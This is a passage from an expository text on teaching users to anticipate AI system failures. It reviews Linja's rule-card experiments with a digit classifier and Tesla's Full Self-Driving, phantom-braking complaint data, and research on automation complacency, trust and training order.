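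Turning posts into a syllabus takes more work. Linja and colleagues' *When Self-Driving Fails* (2022) analyzes what Tesla drivers posted during the first six weeks of the wider FSD test release, which began in October 2021. It splits the posts into 273 statements, each about one event, which two coders independently sorted by theme. Their agreement was 0.92 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Linja's dissertation reports 19 themes, but its published list contains 16.

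Unexpected use of lanes was the most common theme. Both coders assigned 71 statements to it, about a quarter of the total. Unexpected stopping or slowing came next with 43, including "phantom braking", where the car brakes for no reason the driver can see. Jerky rides accounted for 22 statements, and timid approaches to turns and junctions for 20. Only two statements concerned U-turns.

The high kappa means that two people read the posts the same way, but the posts may still give an inaccurate picture of the car. *When Self-Driving Fails* discusses the biases in social media data. Many of the posts describe violated expectations, which helps in finding confusions but skews the count, because drivers rarely post that the car stayed in its lane. Drivers may also make few U-turns, so two complaints about them could reflect a high failure rate or a low one.

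The most surprising incidents also spread the furthest. In February 2026, a driver posted a video complaining that a Tesla had tried to drive into a lake. The video had over 1.2 million views, according to Electrek's *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ tried to drive owner into a lake* (2026), but it documents only one failure. The article also gives the exact software version, which makes the report much more useful to an author.

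Official complaints have similar problems, as an investigation of phantom braking in Teslas shows. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened it in February 2022, after owners' complaints rose from 99 to 314 in about six weeks. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), owners had sent the agency 1,182 reports by the time it closed the case in June 2026, while Tesla's records held 25,731. An outside author working from the public complaints would have seen less than 5% of the total.

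Even the full count, about 25,900 without duplicates, doesn't give a failure rate. Dividing it by the 695,000 cars it came from wouldn't show how often a car brakes needlessly per thousand miles, and most drivers presumably never report the braking. NHTSA also noticed that complaints coincided with publicity, including the opening of the investigation. Reported incidents later fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. Tesla's software updates in early 2022 may have helped, but drivers could also have grown used to the braking and stopped reporting it.

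The complaints do describe the failure well. Typically the car lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road, and the driver pressed the accelerator to override the slowdown. An author could build a lesson from these descriptions without knowing the failure rate, as long as the lesson didn't imply one.

### Choosing which failures to teach

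These searches will find more failures than a short course can cover. Linja chose among the Tesla themes by asking how dangerous each problem was, how often drivers reported it, and whether learning about it would help people understand the system more generally.

Failures often rank high on one criterion and low on another. Phantom braking was part of the second-largest theme in the posts, but NHTSA identified no collisions and closed the case citing "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers", though it added that this was not a finding that no safety defect exists. The lake incident could have been fatal, but a single video doesn't show how often this happens or what caused it, so the only lesson is to keep watching the road, which drivers should already know. Driving down the middle of an unmarked road ranks high on all three criteria. It belongs to the most common theme, it can put the car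 in the path of oncoming traffic, and the possible explanation about kerbs lets drivers predict what will happen on roads they haven't tried.

Linja ended up with four Tesla rules, two on lanes and two on timid approaches. None covers phantom braking, although it is frequent. That seems defensible, since a driver can see an unmarked road coming but gets little warning of a phantom brake. Still, someone writing for nervous highway drivers might reasonably include a rule on it, because a driver who knows about the accelerator is less likely to panic.

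Rare but severe failures are harder to decide on. Ranking by frequency alone would leave them out, but the course would fill up with very unlikely failures if severity were the only criterion. A sensible compromise is to include a rare failure when the learner can do something specific about it, and to cover the rest with a general warning.

Linja also had to describe how often problems occur without knowing the true rates. Measuring how often the car drives down the middle of the road would have required taking a Tesla along many marked and unmarked residential roads, in enough towns and states for the result to generalise. Linja instead used green, yellow and red traffic lights for low, medium and high. Each light combined the problem's likelihood with its danger, so a learner who saw yellow couldn't tell whether the problem was frequent but minor or occasional but dangerous. Two separate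 ratings, even rough ones, would have avoided this.

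## Writing rule cards and practice cases

After choosing a handful of failures, a tutorial's author still has to turn each one into something a newcomer can learn in a few minutes. Linja uses a method called Explicit Rule Learning, which combines rule cards and practice with feedback. The first of Linja's five experiments used only examples. In the other four, three with the digit classifier and one with Tesla's driving system, students predicted what the system would do better with this training than without it. It is less clear how much of the gain came from the rules themselves, or how useful the predictions would be at work.

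### The card

A rule card has four parts: an explanation in words, pictures of cases where the rule holds and where it doesn't, a number showing how often it holds, and a short summary. The card below covers the digit classifier's trouble with unclosed zeros. The rule, the possible reason and the counts come from Linja, and descriptions replace the images.

| Part of the card | Unclosed zeros |
|---|---|
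| Rule | If the writer leaves the circle of a 0 open, the program will often label it 6. |
| Possible reason | An open circle looks more like the 6s that the program learned from than like the 0s. |
| Where the rule holds | Several unclosed 0s, each with the program's label, 6 |
| Where it does not | A few unclosed 0s that the program read correctly anyway, and some closed 0s with the label 0 for comparison |
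| How often | The program labelled 78 of 100 unclosed 0s as 6. It labelled 60 of 100 closed 0s as 0. |
| Summary | Expect a 6 when the circle is open and a 0 when it is closed, but expect plenty of exceptions, especially among closed 0s. |

The rule takes the form "if this, then probably that", so that learners can repeat it to themselves and apply it to new images. The possible reason is a guess, like the one about Tesla's cars and kerbs. Linja also wants the card to give the context in which the rule applies and the changes to an input that would change the output, if the card's author knows them. Learners can keep the card and refer to it while they work.

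The argument for writing the rule down is that learners otherwise have to work out most of it from examples. Someone who sees forty labelled zeros has to decide which of their many features matter, keep several possibilities in mind and check each against the next image.

Research on concept learning broadly supports the format. *Instruction consisting of a rule and set of examples and nonexamples* reports that this combination reliably teaches concepts, and treats instruction and practice as separate components that each help. In *Comparing methods of category learning*, people learned categories more easily when the pictures allowed a compact verbal rule. That favours a card with one short sentence over one with a paragraph of conditions.

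Some failures can't be written as a rule on a card. *Ego depletion interferes with rule-defined category learning but not non-rule-defined category learning* gives the example of striped patterns whose category depends on the combination of the stripes' tilt and fineness. People can't easily put such a boundary into words, and according to the theory the paper describes, they learn it by association. A neural network could easily have failures of this kind, and an author who forces one into a sentence will probably write a rule that is often wrong.

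### The practice questions

Suppose a practice question shows a 0 with a gap at the upper right, and the learner predicts that the program will label it 0. The learner then reads that the answer is wrong, that the rule about unclosed zeros applied, and why it applied to this image. After a correct answer, the learner reads a confirmation and the same reminder of the rule.

So each question is another chance to learn the rule, even for someone who has never seen the card. This matters a good deal for interpreting the experiments.

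### Four studies with handwritten digits

In the first four studies, students looked at handwritten digits and predicted the program's label for each. They answered 32 questions on each of four pairs of easily confused digits, or 128 in all. Every student went through every condition in their study, with a different pair of digits for each condition. Linja rotated which pair went with which condition across four versions of the study, so that no kind of training always went with the easiest pair.

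The table shows the average percentage of correct predictions. Since the program had misread half of the test images, guessing would give about 50%.

| Study | Students | No training | Examples only | Card only | Practice only | Card and practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | | 51–56% | | | |
| 2 | 51 | 65% | 69% | | 73% | 73% |
| 3 | 45 | 73% | 81% | | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 46 | 74% | | 85% | 88% | 91% |

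Study 1 used only examples, 40 for each pair of digits. For one pair a student saw only the program's successes, for another only its failures, and for the other two a mixture. Successes alone gave 51%, failures alone 56%, and the mixtures 55% and 56%. All three kinds of training that included failures did significantly better than successes alone, though none of them did well. (Students could also answer "I don't know", which Linja scored as wrong. Study 2 dropped that option, which may account for a little of the improvement after Study 1.)

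For Study 2, Linja made each pair of digits run in one direction only, so students saw 0s labelled 6 but no longer saw 6s labelled 0. Linja also replaced images that fitted no pattern and reworded the instructions to stress that students should predict the program's answer, not give their own. The study introduced the cards, the practice questions and an untrained comparison. Linja reports significant differences between all four conditions, which is hard to reconcile with two of them scoring 73%. Even if the unrounded averages differ, a gap of less than one percentage point has no practical importance.

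Study 3 kept the same four conditions but changed the images again. Linja removed images that had appeared in both training and the test, and chose images to which exactly one rule applied. The example condition and the cards now showed the same images. All the differences between conditions were significant.

Study 4 tested the card alone instead of the examples. Every kind of training did significantly better than none, and the card and practice together did significantly better than the card alone. Practice alone didn't differ significantly from either. The improvement from adding a card to practice was significant in Study 3 (87% to 92%) but not in Study 4 (88% to 91%).

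The scores rise from study to study, which Linja attributes, probably correctly, to more careful selection of the images. This rise isn't evidence that the training works, because untrained students also scored higher, with 73% in Study 3 compared with 65% in Study 2. The questions had apparently become easier even without training, so the useful comparisons are between scores in the same row.

Untrained scores well above 50% suggest that people could already guess many of the failures, such as an unclosed 0 being mistaken for a 6. A tutorial would have more to teach about a system with stranger failures, although the rules might also be harder to learn. Scores also differed significantly between digit pairs in all four studies, so an average of 91% doesn't mean that every rule worked equally well.

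### How much the rules added

In Study 3, students scored 92% in the rules condition and 81% in the examples condition. The students in the rules condition had also practised and received feedback, so the 11-point gap combines the effect of the rules with the effect of the practice. Using the same pictures in both conditions was a good control, because it rules out the possibility that the cards had better examples.

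The card on its own isolates the rule better, but it can be compared with examples only across two studies. Students given the card scored 85% in Study 4, 11 points above those with no training. Students given examples scored 81% in Study 3, 8 points above those with no training. On that rough comparison, stating the rule and its frequency added about three points to what students gained from the pictures. Different students took part in the two studies, and nobody has tested whether a gap that small is real. Linja concludes that even the separate components worked better than examples. The evidence is good for practice, which beat examples by six points within Study 3, but weak for the card.

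The results for practice alone don't settle the matter either, because the feedback stated the rule. Testing whether practice needs rules would require another group that practised on the same images and was told only whether each answer was right, and none of the five experiments had one. Answering questions may teach people more than looking at pictures does. That would not be surprising, since Linja cites research in which taking memory tests improved long-term retention.

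Finding and wording a rule takes someone who has studied the system closely, whereas a computer can mark any number of predictions as right or wrong. If marking alone worked as well as giving the rule, the expert would only have to choose the cases for a tutorial, and the method could also be used for failures that nobody can describe.

Study time could also have affected the results, because Linja made students spend at least a minute on each card but set no minimum for the examples. The tests came straight after the training, so the scores don't show what students would remember a week later.

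### From the test to ordinary use

From Study 3 onwards, each test image fitted exactly one rule. That is a sensible way to check whether students have learned the rules, but in ordinary use some images will fit two rules that disagree, many will fit none, and others will be exceptions. A learner who applied the zero rule perfectly to the 200 zeros that Linja counted would be right only 69% of the time. Students who averaged 91% or 92% across the four pairs probably saw far fewer exceptions than there were among those zeros.

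Comparing Studies 2 and 3 gives a rough idea of how much the selection mattered. The card and practice raised scores over no training by 8 points in Study 2, which used less tidy images, and by 19 points in Study 3. For an ordinary stream of digits, I expect the benefit to be closer to 8 points.

A separate problem is that half of the labels in the digit studies were wrong, compared with 10.8% of the program's labels on its ordinary test images. The table shows what would happen over 1,000 images if a trained student were right 91% of the time, both when the program is right and when it is wrong.

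| | Half of labels wrong | 10.8% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that the student predicts | 455 | 98 |
| Errors that the student misses | 45 | 10 |
| Correct labels that the student expects to be wrong | 45 | 80 |
| False alarms as a share of predicted failures | 9% | 45% |

In general, if *a* is the student's accuracy and *e* is the program's error rate, the share of predicted failures that are false alarms is

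(1 − *a*)(1 − *e*) / [(1 − *a*)(1 − *e*) + *ae*].

With *a* = 0.91 and *e* = 0.108, this comes to 0.080 / (0.080 + 0.098), or about 45%. The student is no worse at the task than before, but there are far more correct labels to be mistaken about.

How much this matters depends on what the student does with the prediction. A clerk who took a second look whenever they expected an error would check 178 images instead of 1,000 and find 98 of the 108 errors, an excellent result for a short course. A clerk who rejected those 178 labels without looking would discard 80 correct ones along with 98 wrong ones. Overall, the trained student's predictions are 91% accurate, barely better than the 89.2% from always expecting the program to be right.

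Training would still help a lot under these assumptions. An untrained student with 74% accuracy would raise 232 false alarms while catching 80 errors, so about three quarters of the alarms would be false.

The 45% is illustrative because Linja doesn't report separate accuracy for correct and wrong outputs. If students were right about 97% of correct outputs and 85% of wrong ones, their test average would still be 91%, but only 23% of the failures they predicted would be false alarms. If they were right about 85% of correct outputs and 97% of wrong ones, 56% of those predictions would be false alarms. People who knew that the program was usually right would presumably predict fewer failures, which would reduce false alarms and increase missed errors.

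### The Tesla study

Study 5 applied the method to self-driving cars, whose failures are harder to guess and more important. Linja recruited 47 students who had driving licences but no experience of self-driving cars. Each learned either the two rules about lanes or the two about timid approaches, such as the car waiting at a stop sign until every other vehicle had cleared the junction, including those that had arrived after it.

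The students read the first card, answered two practice questions, and did the same for the second. They then answered four more questions without being told which of the two rules applied. The questions used clips of 15 to 25 seconds, mostly from videos that Tesla drivers had posted on YouTube. Each clip froze at a critical moment, and the student had to say what the car would do next.

In the test, students watched three clips for each of the four rules and typed their predictions. Their scores were 30% higher on the rules they had learned than on those they hadn't, a significant difference. Typing an answer is harder than picking one of two digits, so this result is in some ways more impressive than the classifier results. It also shows that an outsider can write a usable course about a commercial product, since Linja had no access to a car or to Tesla's software.

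The clips gave students some help that a driver wouldn't get. Where a scene was ambiguous, Linja added text or drew a box around the relevant part of the screen. The freeze also signalled that something was about to happen. On the road, the driver has to notice the missing lane lines unprompted, perhaps after an uneventful half hour.

The test can't show whether students understood the system more generally, although Linja hopes students will learn its underlying logic from the rules. If learning about lanes had helped with stop signs, scores on the untrained rules would have risen too, and detecting that would have required comparison with a group that had no training.

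Students filled in a trust questionnaire three times. Their average fell from 3.07 at the start to 2.87 after the training and 2.70 after the test, a significant change over the session. (The dissertation's text describes a five-point scale but a table heading gives the highest score as six, so students began either about neutral or slightly below it.)

Two parts of the questionnaire moved in opposite directions after the training. The average for the car's reliability and competence fell from 3.10 to 2.73, while the average for how understandable and predictable it was rose from 3.11 to 3.23. A good lesson on failures should have roughly this effect. After the test, both averages were lower, at 2.55 and 2.99. Half of the test covered rules that the students had never seen, and some told Linja that this had surprised them, so the last drop may have more to do with the unexpectedly hard test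 than with the car.

No untrained group filled in the questionnaire, so we can't tell how much trust would have fallen just from watching a car make mistakes. Linja lists higher trust among the goals of the method and suggests later versions may need to help trust recover, for instance by showing more successes. Showing more successes seems right only if they are representative. In interviews with 13 of the students, five said the course had made them less likely to buy such a car, four said more likely, and four said neither. If the lessons were accurate, there is no obvious reason to want a different split.

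### No computed explanations and no decisions

None of the five experiments gave participants an algorithm-generated explanation. Linja treats examples as a form of local explanation, but the examples showed only an image and its label, whereas a heat map would have marked the part of the image that mattered. Better results than examples therefore don't show that cognitive tutorials would outperform the algorithms they might replace.

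The nearest comparison is a study by other researchers, *Play MNIST For Me!* (2021), which reports two experiments with 349 people and a neural network that classified digits from MNIST, the same collection of handwriting that Linja used. An algorithm explained the network's answers by showing similar cases. People who saw these explanations judged the network's mistakes to be more correct than people who didn't. This may be because similar cases make a mistake seem reasonable, for example when the network reads a 0 as a 6 and the explanation shows a 6 that looks much like it. A rule card instead uses similar pictures to teach people to expect the mistake. However, the experiments measured how correct the labels seemed, not whether people could predict them, so they don't show which method would have worked better.

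The students also never had to decide whether to use the system's answer. They only predicted that the program would say 6 or that the car would drift to the middle of the road. Prediction may still be worth measuring on its own, because a lesson can teach people where a system fails even if they lack the skill to do better themselves. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) proposes judging lessons on failure patterns by how well people predict errors, instead of by how accurate the person and the AI are together.

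But prediction doesn't guarantee good decisions. In an experiment in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), people could make a prediction themselves or defer to an AI. They first worked through nine teaching examples, each on a different topic, such as soccer or politics, to learn where the AI was good or bad. The teaching made them better at recognising when to rely on themselves, but not when to defer. It used examples without rule cards, so cards might work better. But cards could also be worse at teaching people when to defer, because people can learn from a card about a failure when to doubt the system, but little about when to believe it.

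### Choosing and ordering the cases

Despite these gaps, Study 1 supports including failures among the examples, though the benefit was only four or five points. Studies 3 and 4 support practice questions with feedback that names the rule. They are also evidence against handing out a card without practice, which did significantly worse than card and practice together. Linja suggests that experts could skip the practice because they already have organised knowledge to fit the rule into. That is plausible, but there is no evidence for it yet because all the participants were novices.

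Practice should use images that are not on the card. In Study 2, some test images had already appeared in training, so a student could have got those right by remembering them.

The order of the cases may matter for some learners. *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences* describes an experiment by Goldwater and colleagues that compared people inclined to look for rules with people inclined to memorise examples. The rule-seekers found the underlying rule when cases from the same category mostly came together, but focused on superficial features when the categories alternated. The order made no difference to the memorisers. Study 1 found almost no difference between the two orders (55% and 56%), but it averaged over everyone and involved no cards. *Instruction consisting of a rule and set of examples and nonexamples* raises the possibility that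 clear instruction makes such details of practice less important. The sequence in the Tesla study is a sensible default. Learners practise each rule separately on a few cases, then work through a mixed set, because nobody at work will tell them which rule applies.

The pictures on the card need as much care as the sentence. *Ignore Similarity If You Can* describes experiments in which people received a rule that always worked, along with examples of it. They still paid attention to how much a new item resembled the examples, even when this led them to the wrong answer. If every unclosed zero on the card slants to the right, some learners will start looking for slanted zeros. The examples should differ in everything except the gap, and the card should include closed zeros that otherwise look very similar to the unclosed ones. The Discovery platform can help to find these, since users can search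 it for cases with similar images or errors, according to the *XAI Discovery Platform* page of XAITK, a toolkit for explainable AI.

Course writers should also tell learners what the course doesn't cover. In the experiment on deferring, people who had been taught decided better when to defer on the nine topics they had practised than on two they hadn't. The gap was 8.36 points on a measure that penalises both deferring wrongly and failing to defer. People who hadn't been taught showed no such gap. Course writers can't assume that learners will apply a lesson to new topics, and the Tesla students' surprise suggests that learners may not realise when a lesson no longer applies.

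Showing failures more often than they really occur makes sense during practice, because at the natural rate a learner would see about eight correct digits for each mistake. But it could also lead learners to greatly underestimate the system. In *Play MNIST For Me!*, trust was already falling once errors passed about 4%. A reasonable solution is to end the practice with a run of cases at the natural error rate, say two errors in twenty digits, and to count false alarms as well as missed errors in the learner's score.

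The card's figures need the same correction. If the earlier estimate for ordinary use is right, the program reads most unclosed zeros correctly, and "will often label it 6" would mislead people. Better wording would be that the program is about four times as likely to misread a 0 when the circle is open, so learners should check those labels instead of expecting them to be wrong.

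## Letting users explore the system and meet its failures

A rule card covers only the failures its author chose. People who explore a system can also test beliefs the author never thought of, such as a fraud analyst's theory that the detector is more likely to flag transactions at petrol stations. They get a sense of how often the system is right and some practice at noticing errors, which is harder than reading about them. However, exploring takes longer than reading a card, and people can easily draw the wrong conclusion from what they see.

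### The Discovery Platform

Mueller and colleagues developed the Discovery Platform, where users browse and search a classifier's successes and errors and work out their own explanations for them. With the digit program, for example, a user could call up 0s that the program labelled 6, notice the gaps in the circles, and then look for unclosed 0s that it classified correctly.

This works well with ten digits but would be difficult with a thousand categories. *ConceptExplainer* (2022) describes a browsing tool that gives users more guidance. Users start from a chart of the classifier's accuracy on each category and can filter out all but the worst. A map then groups similar categories into circles, coloured by their average accuracy, and a confusion matrix shows which of the selected categories the classifier mixes up.

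Filtering for errors can make the program seem worse than it is. Someone who spends twenty minutes looking at misread 0s may conclude that the program is hopeless, although it reads about nine digits in ten correctly. A simple remedy is to have users switch now and then to a random sample. Browsing, like Linja's counts, can't confirm what causes an error. To confirm a cause, the user has to change something and run the system again.

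### Six weeks of ordinary use

People might work all this out if they used the system for long enough. In *How it Works* (2007), Tullio, Dey and colleagues followed eight office workers for six weeks to see how their mental models developed. Screens outside their managers' offices showed a colour between red and green to indicate whether the manager could be interrupted. The software estimated this from signals such as typing and talking, after the managers had spent three months answering regular prompts about how interruptible they were. Half of the workers also saw a simple computed explanation, which listed up to three of the signals that had contributed most to the current colour.

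The workers did drop some misconceptions. They named fewer signals as the weeks passed, while the number of correct ones stayed at about two, so a larger share of what they believed was true. Their reasons were not always good. One person correctly ruled out cameras, but on the grounds that they were "too Big Brother". Another ruled out sound, which the software did use, because the display hadn't changed after a conversation in the manager's office.

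The workers' ideas of how the system turned signals into a colour hardly changed. One worker believed throughout that the manager set the colour by hand. When the screen was red and the manager was free, the worker assumed the manager had forgotten to press the key. The displayed signals didn't help, because the worker took them for the manager's justification. Seeing the signals made no significant difference to what the group thought the software used. Those who learned of a new signal from the screen had usually stopped mentioning it a week later.

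Eight people is a small sample, and they had little reason to study the display. They reported relying on it in only nine of 43 short surveys about their visits. A fraud analyst who uses a detector all day would probably learn more. But the worker who thought the display was controlled manually could have kept believing that for years, since a forgotten key press could explain any wrong colour. Seeing the screen change while the manager talked, hands away from the keyboard, would have been much harder to reconcile with that theory.

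### One change at a time

In a guided session, a trainer or a worksheet gets the learner to run tests of this kind. Suppose the fraud detector has flagged a card charged in New York at 14:00 and in Toronto at 14:45. The analyst thinks that the detector works out whether anyone could have made the journey in time. (In fact, it flags charges in two countries within two hours.) A first exercise could have five steps:

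1. Predict. The trainer proposes moving the second charge to Los Angeles and asks what will happen. The analyst writes down that the flag will stay, since Los Angeles is much further away.
2. Alter one input. The analyst changes the city and leaves the times and amounts alone.
3. Observe. The flag disappears.
4. Explain. The journey became longer and the detector lost interest, so it can't be judging journeys. The border is now the obvious suspect.
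5. Revise. The analyst writes down a new belief that another test could refute, such as "it only flags charges in different countries", and tries a pair of charges in Detroit and Windsor.

Writing the prediction down makes it harder to decide afterwards that the result was obvious. The exercise also shows the analyst that the detector does not flag a card when a thief uses its number in New York and Los Angeles on the same afternoon, a failure the analyst would never find by browsing flagged cards.

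Research on teaching supports this much guidance. In a 2011 meta-analysis, Alfieri and colleagues found that people who had to discover things unaided learned somewhat less than people who received explicit instruction. People who had help with discovery, such as feedback, worked examples or prompts to explain, learned somewhat more than people taught in other ways. These studies weren't about AI systems, but they suggest that a browsing tool without guidance is a poor substitute for a tutorial.

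Another line of research seems to favour letting people explore with little guidance. Error management training gives learners a brief introduction to software and then tasks that soon become difficult, with an overview of the commands but no step-by-step instructions. Trainers tell learners that errors are good because they learn so much from them. Van der Meij and Flacke (2020), in *A Review on Error-Inclusive Approaches to Software Documentation and Training*, summarise Keith and Frese's 2008 meta-analysis of 24 such studies. Learners trained this way did no better than others during training but did better afterwards, especially on tasks they hadn't practised. The encouraging message about errors improved results independently of the exploration.

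The two meta-analyses conflict less than they seem to, because learners in error management training get a fair amount of help: the overview of commands, often a handout on how to deal with errors, and an instructor who steps in once they have tried for a while.

A bigger problem for tutorial writers is that the errors in this research are the learner's own, such as choosing the wrong command. Van der Meij and Flacke distinguish these from software faults. An analyst who sees the detector miss a theft has made no error, except perhaps in expecting the detector to catch it. The research therefore supports letting people make wrong predictions more directly than showing them a system's failures. It also suggests that trainers shouldn't worry if learners do badly during the session.

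Van der Meij and Flacke mention a study of manuals that put information about errors next to the relevant instructions. At 14% of the opportunities, users completed a step correctly and then went back to make the mistake on purpose. This curiosity is encouraging, and adding a line such as "try to make it fail" to a rule card could prompt the same behaviour.

### Drivers who know the limits in advance

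Beggiato and Krems (2013) tested whether users need a description of a system's failures before they meet them. The system was adaptive cruise control, which holds a car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead but can't handle every situation. Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, describes the experiment, which divided 51 drivers into three groups. One group read a correct description of the system, one read a description that left out its problems, and one read about extra problems that never occurred. All the drivers then used the same cruise control on the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks.

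With experience, the groups' mental models converged on the correct description, but drivers who hadn't been told about the system's problems learned about them by encountering them while driving. Everyone also had a visual task to do while driving, and the researchers assumed that drivers who expected trouble would spend less time on it. Correctly informed drivers cut back on the task when a difficult situation arose. Those who had read the flattering description did so only after the system had failed once in that kind of situation.

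Trust followed a different pattern, rising steadily among the correctly informed drivers and among those given false warnings, who started lower. It fell throughout among drivers who hadn't heard about the real problems. So a failure need not reduce trust if the user expected it. Linja's Tesla students did lose trust, but they had watched a series of failures with little ordinary driving in between.

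The false warnings faded from drivers' mental models, and these drivers were already less alert to the supposed problems on their second drive. True warnings about rare problems might fade in the same way, because drivers who haven't yet met a problem can't tell whether the warning about it is true.

In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues studied this on a real road. Fifteen drivers read the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. According to Beggiato's dissertation, learning, trust and acceptance levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours at the wheel. Limits that the drivers hadn't encountered tended to fade from their mental models, even though the manual had described them. The dissertation recommends periodic reminders, for instance on the car's display.

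This is awkward for tutorials. Users forget the rare failures first, and those are the ones they are least likely to learn from experience.

### Operators who met failures in training

Reading about a failure may also be less effective than experiencing one. A group at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested this in a simulation where participants supervised a spacecraft's life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, gave a diagnosis and proposed a repair. Participants could check the aid by clicking on gauges, which then stayed visible for ten seconds. The researchers used these clicks to measure how much each person checked.

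The aid could fail by giving a wrong diagnosis or by missing a fault. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) used wrong diagnoses in an experiment with 24 people. Participants who had seen wrong diagnoses during training later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than those who only knew that it could fail. In the test, 21% of participants, or about five people, still followed a wrong diagnosis. With so few errors, the experiment could hardly show whether the training prevented them.

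In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey instead used faults that the diagnostic aid missed. They warned 23 engineering students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For about half of the students, the aid also missed two of the ten training faults, and the experimenter told these students about the misses. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

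| | Only warned | Warned, and met two missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge checks per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The best evidence in these studies for letting people meet failures comes from the first missed fault. All the students had been warned, but the warning alone did very little. By the second missed fault, the students who had only been warned had almost caught up with those who had met failures in training, because the first one had taught them the same lesson. Whether training is worthwhile therefore depends on how much harm the first missed fault does. There is none in a simulator, but somebody loses money when a theft is missed.

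The last row of the table is more worrying. Students who had learned to watch for missed faults were no better at rejecting a wrong diagnosis and didn't check the diagnoses any more carefully. Bahner and colleagues see this as partly good, because people can distrust one function of a system without distrusting the rest. It also means that a tutorial can't show users one kind of failure and expect that to prepare them for all the others.

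Experiencing one kind of failure may make people trust a system too much when it fails in another way. Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016) trained 45 people for three and a half hours with an aid that either was fully reliable, gave wrong diagnoses or missed faults, and tested everyone a week later on both kinds of failure. People who had trained with the aid that missed faults showed a very strong tendency to follow it when it gave a wrong diagnosis. One possible reason is that they had learned that the aid sometimes missed faults, and concluded that any diagnosis it did give was correct. Similarly, an analyst who has just discovered that the detector misses thefts within one country might start to believe every flag it raises.

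The groups in that study began the test with different levels of trust in the aid, but the differences disappeared during the test, so a trust questionnaire at the end would have missed the effect of the training.

### Checking more and catching the error

More checking only helps if people notice what they find. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied this in two experiments with a version of the same simulation. In the first, 11 of the 18 people who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened every gauge they needed to see that it was wrong. They had trained thoroughly, and the readings plainly contradicted the aid. People who caught the error spent longer than usual on the contradictory readings, while those who missed it spent no longer on them than on any others.

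In the second experiment, 88 people worked with the aid until it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end. The simulation then stopped, and the researchers asked the participants what they had looked at. Eleven people had followed the wrong advice, five of them after checking everything. Four of those five couldn't correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow had been normal when it had been much lower. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Across both experiments, 16 of the 29 people who followed wrong advice had done all the necessary checks.

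In the second experiment, the aid also made a mistake at the start of the session for half of the participants. These participants then checked 97.4% of the readings needed to verify its correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the rest, and did not take significantly longer. Their trust dropped sharply after the early mistake and took about twenty correct diagnoses to recover, but they kept checking just as carefully while it recovered. Of these 44 people, 2 followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who hadn't seen the early mistake.

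The difference is large, but one more error in the first group would have made it non-significant by the same test. How long the benefit lasts is even less certain. When the aid gave five correct diagnoses before its final mistake, the wrong advice misled none of the 22 people who had seen it fail before and 6 of the 22 who hadn't. After twenty correct diagnoses, it misled 2 and 3 people respectively. The groups are too small to show whether the protection lasted.

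In 2010, two years before these experiments appeared, Manzey and Raja Parasuraman concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training or instructions cannot prevent people from following wrong automated advice. The later results are consistent with this if "prevent" means stop entirely, but they also suggest that experiencing a failure can make people follow wrong advice less often, at least for a while.

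A trainer could try to address the looking-but-not-seeing problem by having learners in a practice case write down what a gauge reads, or how far apart two shops are, before they see the system's answer. Writing this down forces them to process the evidence, which clicking doesn't. None of the Berlin experiments tried this, so it is only a suggestion.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey also didn't count how often students rejected a correct diagnosis. Their training seems to have reduced overreliance, but we can't tell from their measures whether it increased underreliance.

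### Successes first or failures first

An author who includes both successes and failures must also choose their order. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, studied how first impressions of an explainable AI system affect its users. A survey, *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), reports that people who saw the system's strengths early relied on it too much and made significantly more errors. People who saw its weaknesses early made fewer errors because they relied more on themselves, but they underestimated what the system could do.

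People who saw the system's strengths first tended to form a more accurate mental model of it, yet they used it worse. This counts against the claim that understanding leads to appropriate reliance, and is a reason to measure understanding and reliance separately.

A study of 27 radiologists illustrates what can happen when wrong suggestions follow a run of correct ones. The review *Augmentation or erosion* reports that Dratsch and colleagues showed them 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Every reader saw the ten correct suggestions first,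 so the study can't separate the effect of that opening run from the effect of having a suggestion at all. But a vendor's demonstration would look much like those ten cases, and a hospital that used one as its training would be taking a considerable risk.

Starting with failures is risky too. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) cites a 2015 finding by Dietvorst and colleagues that people tend to avoid an algorithm once they have seen it make an error. The best compromise is probably to show perhaps three or four successes, then a failure in the same sitting, and then a mixture of both. The early successes give the failure some context but are too few for the learner to get used to agreeing with the system.

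The right order may also depend on who is learning. An article in The Psychologist describes an experiment in which people supervised automated search teams. Video gamers started out less sceptical of the automation than other people. Gamers who received a negative introduction to the system intervened more often to correct the search teams and performed better. Somebody who already distrusts the system presumably needs a positive one, so it would be sensible to ask learners what they expect before choosing the first cases.

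### Planning a session and its refreshers

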